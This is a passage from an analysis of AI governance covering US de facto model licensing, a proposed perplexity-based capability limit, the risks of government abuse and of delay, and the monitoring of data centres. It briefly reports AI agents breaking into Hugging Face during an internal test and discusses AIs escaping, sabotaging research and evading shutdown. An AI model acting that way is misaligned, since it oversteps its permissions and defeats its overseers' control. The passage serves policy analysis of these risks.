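The United States has started much more modestly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

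The government could do this because it knew which companies had the models and could threaten their sales. Even for those companies, the framework has a serious gap, since an AI can escape or sabotage research before anyone plans its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. The nine people might never release anything, so a rule about releases would not affect them.

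In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

They suggest *perplexity* as a measure, which describes how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit does not become outdated when training gets cheaper. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for that reason.

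Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but also described some drawbacks. Perplexity measures a model after it has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay below the limit and still make its AI much more capable with further reinforcement learning.

The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, though companies could add numerical limits and inspectors later.

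A limit on ability applies in principle to a model trained on one card as much as to one trained on a million chips, but nobody can measure a model without knowing it exists. Perplexity might also reveal little about the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which would not get most of its ability from imitating text.

### Abuse and delay

Any government able to stop dangerous research can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Secrecy would make such favouritism harder to detect. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release details about its testing framework, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it treated companies equally.

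Leaving companies alone can concentrate power too. Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power second, after loss of control, among the dangers that Plan A is meant to reduce. If a company automates its research and its AIs obey perfectly, its unelected chief executive may command a large number of superintelligences.

The risk of abuse also depends on how small a dangerous project can be. If such a project needs a huge data centre, inspectors can visit a limited number of industrial sites and leave everyone else alone. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that a leading AI chip costs $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. If a dangerous project needs only one gaming card, governments would have to watch what millions of people do on their own computers to achieve the same degree of safety. Regulation is therefore both less effective and more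 oppressive if small projects can be dangerous.

Delay also has downsides. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, and some people would die waiting for them. Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed limits would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that people could keep using the AI they already have and that governments could make exceptions for medical AI. He seems right that the economy would not crash, but the limits would still reduce growth, and a medical exception would not allow all the discoveries that a more general AI might make.

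The value of a delay depends partly on how many other projects could build the same system. If only three large companies can build the next system, stopping them for a year gives safety researchers another year to work. If a hundred small teams are close behind, stopping the three may only let a less careful project build it first.

### Measures that do not depend on finding the project

Some preparations would help whether the first project was small or large. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, better medical defences against engineered diseases and help for people defending against AI-enabled attacks. A secure power grid is also harder for any AI to attack. These measures take years to put in place, so governments would have to begin before they had any warning.

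Published safety research could also help both projects. The nine people cannot afford a large safety team, but they can read what other teams have found. This helps only if the findings apply to their AI and they choose to follow them. Methods designed for language models might not work on a very different algorithm.

Monitoring data centres could also catch a small project at a later stage. The nine people might train their AI without attracting attention, but if it then needed thousands of chips, it would have to buy, rent or steal them. An operator who noticed a new customer using an unusual amount of computing power, or unfamiliar programs running after a break-in, could report the activity and shut the programs down. This would work only if the AI still needed more hardware when the operator noticed, and people could still switch it off.
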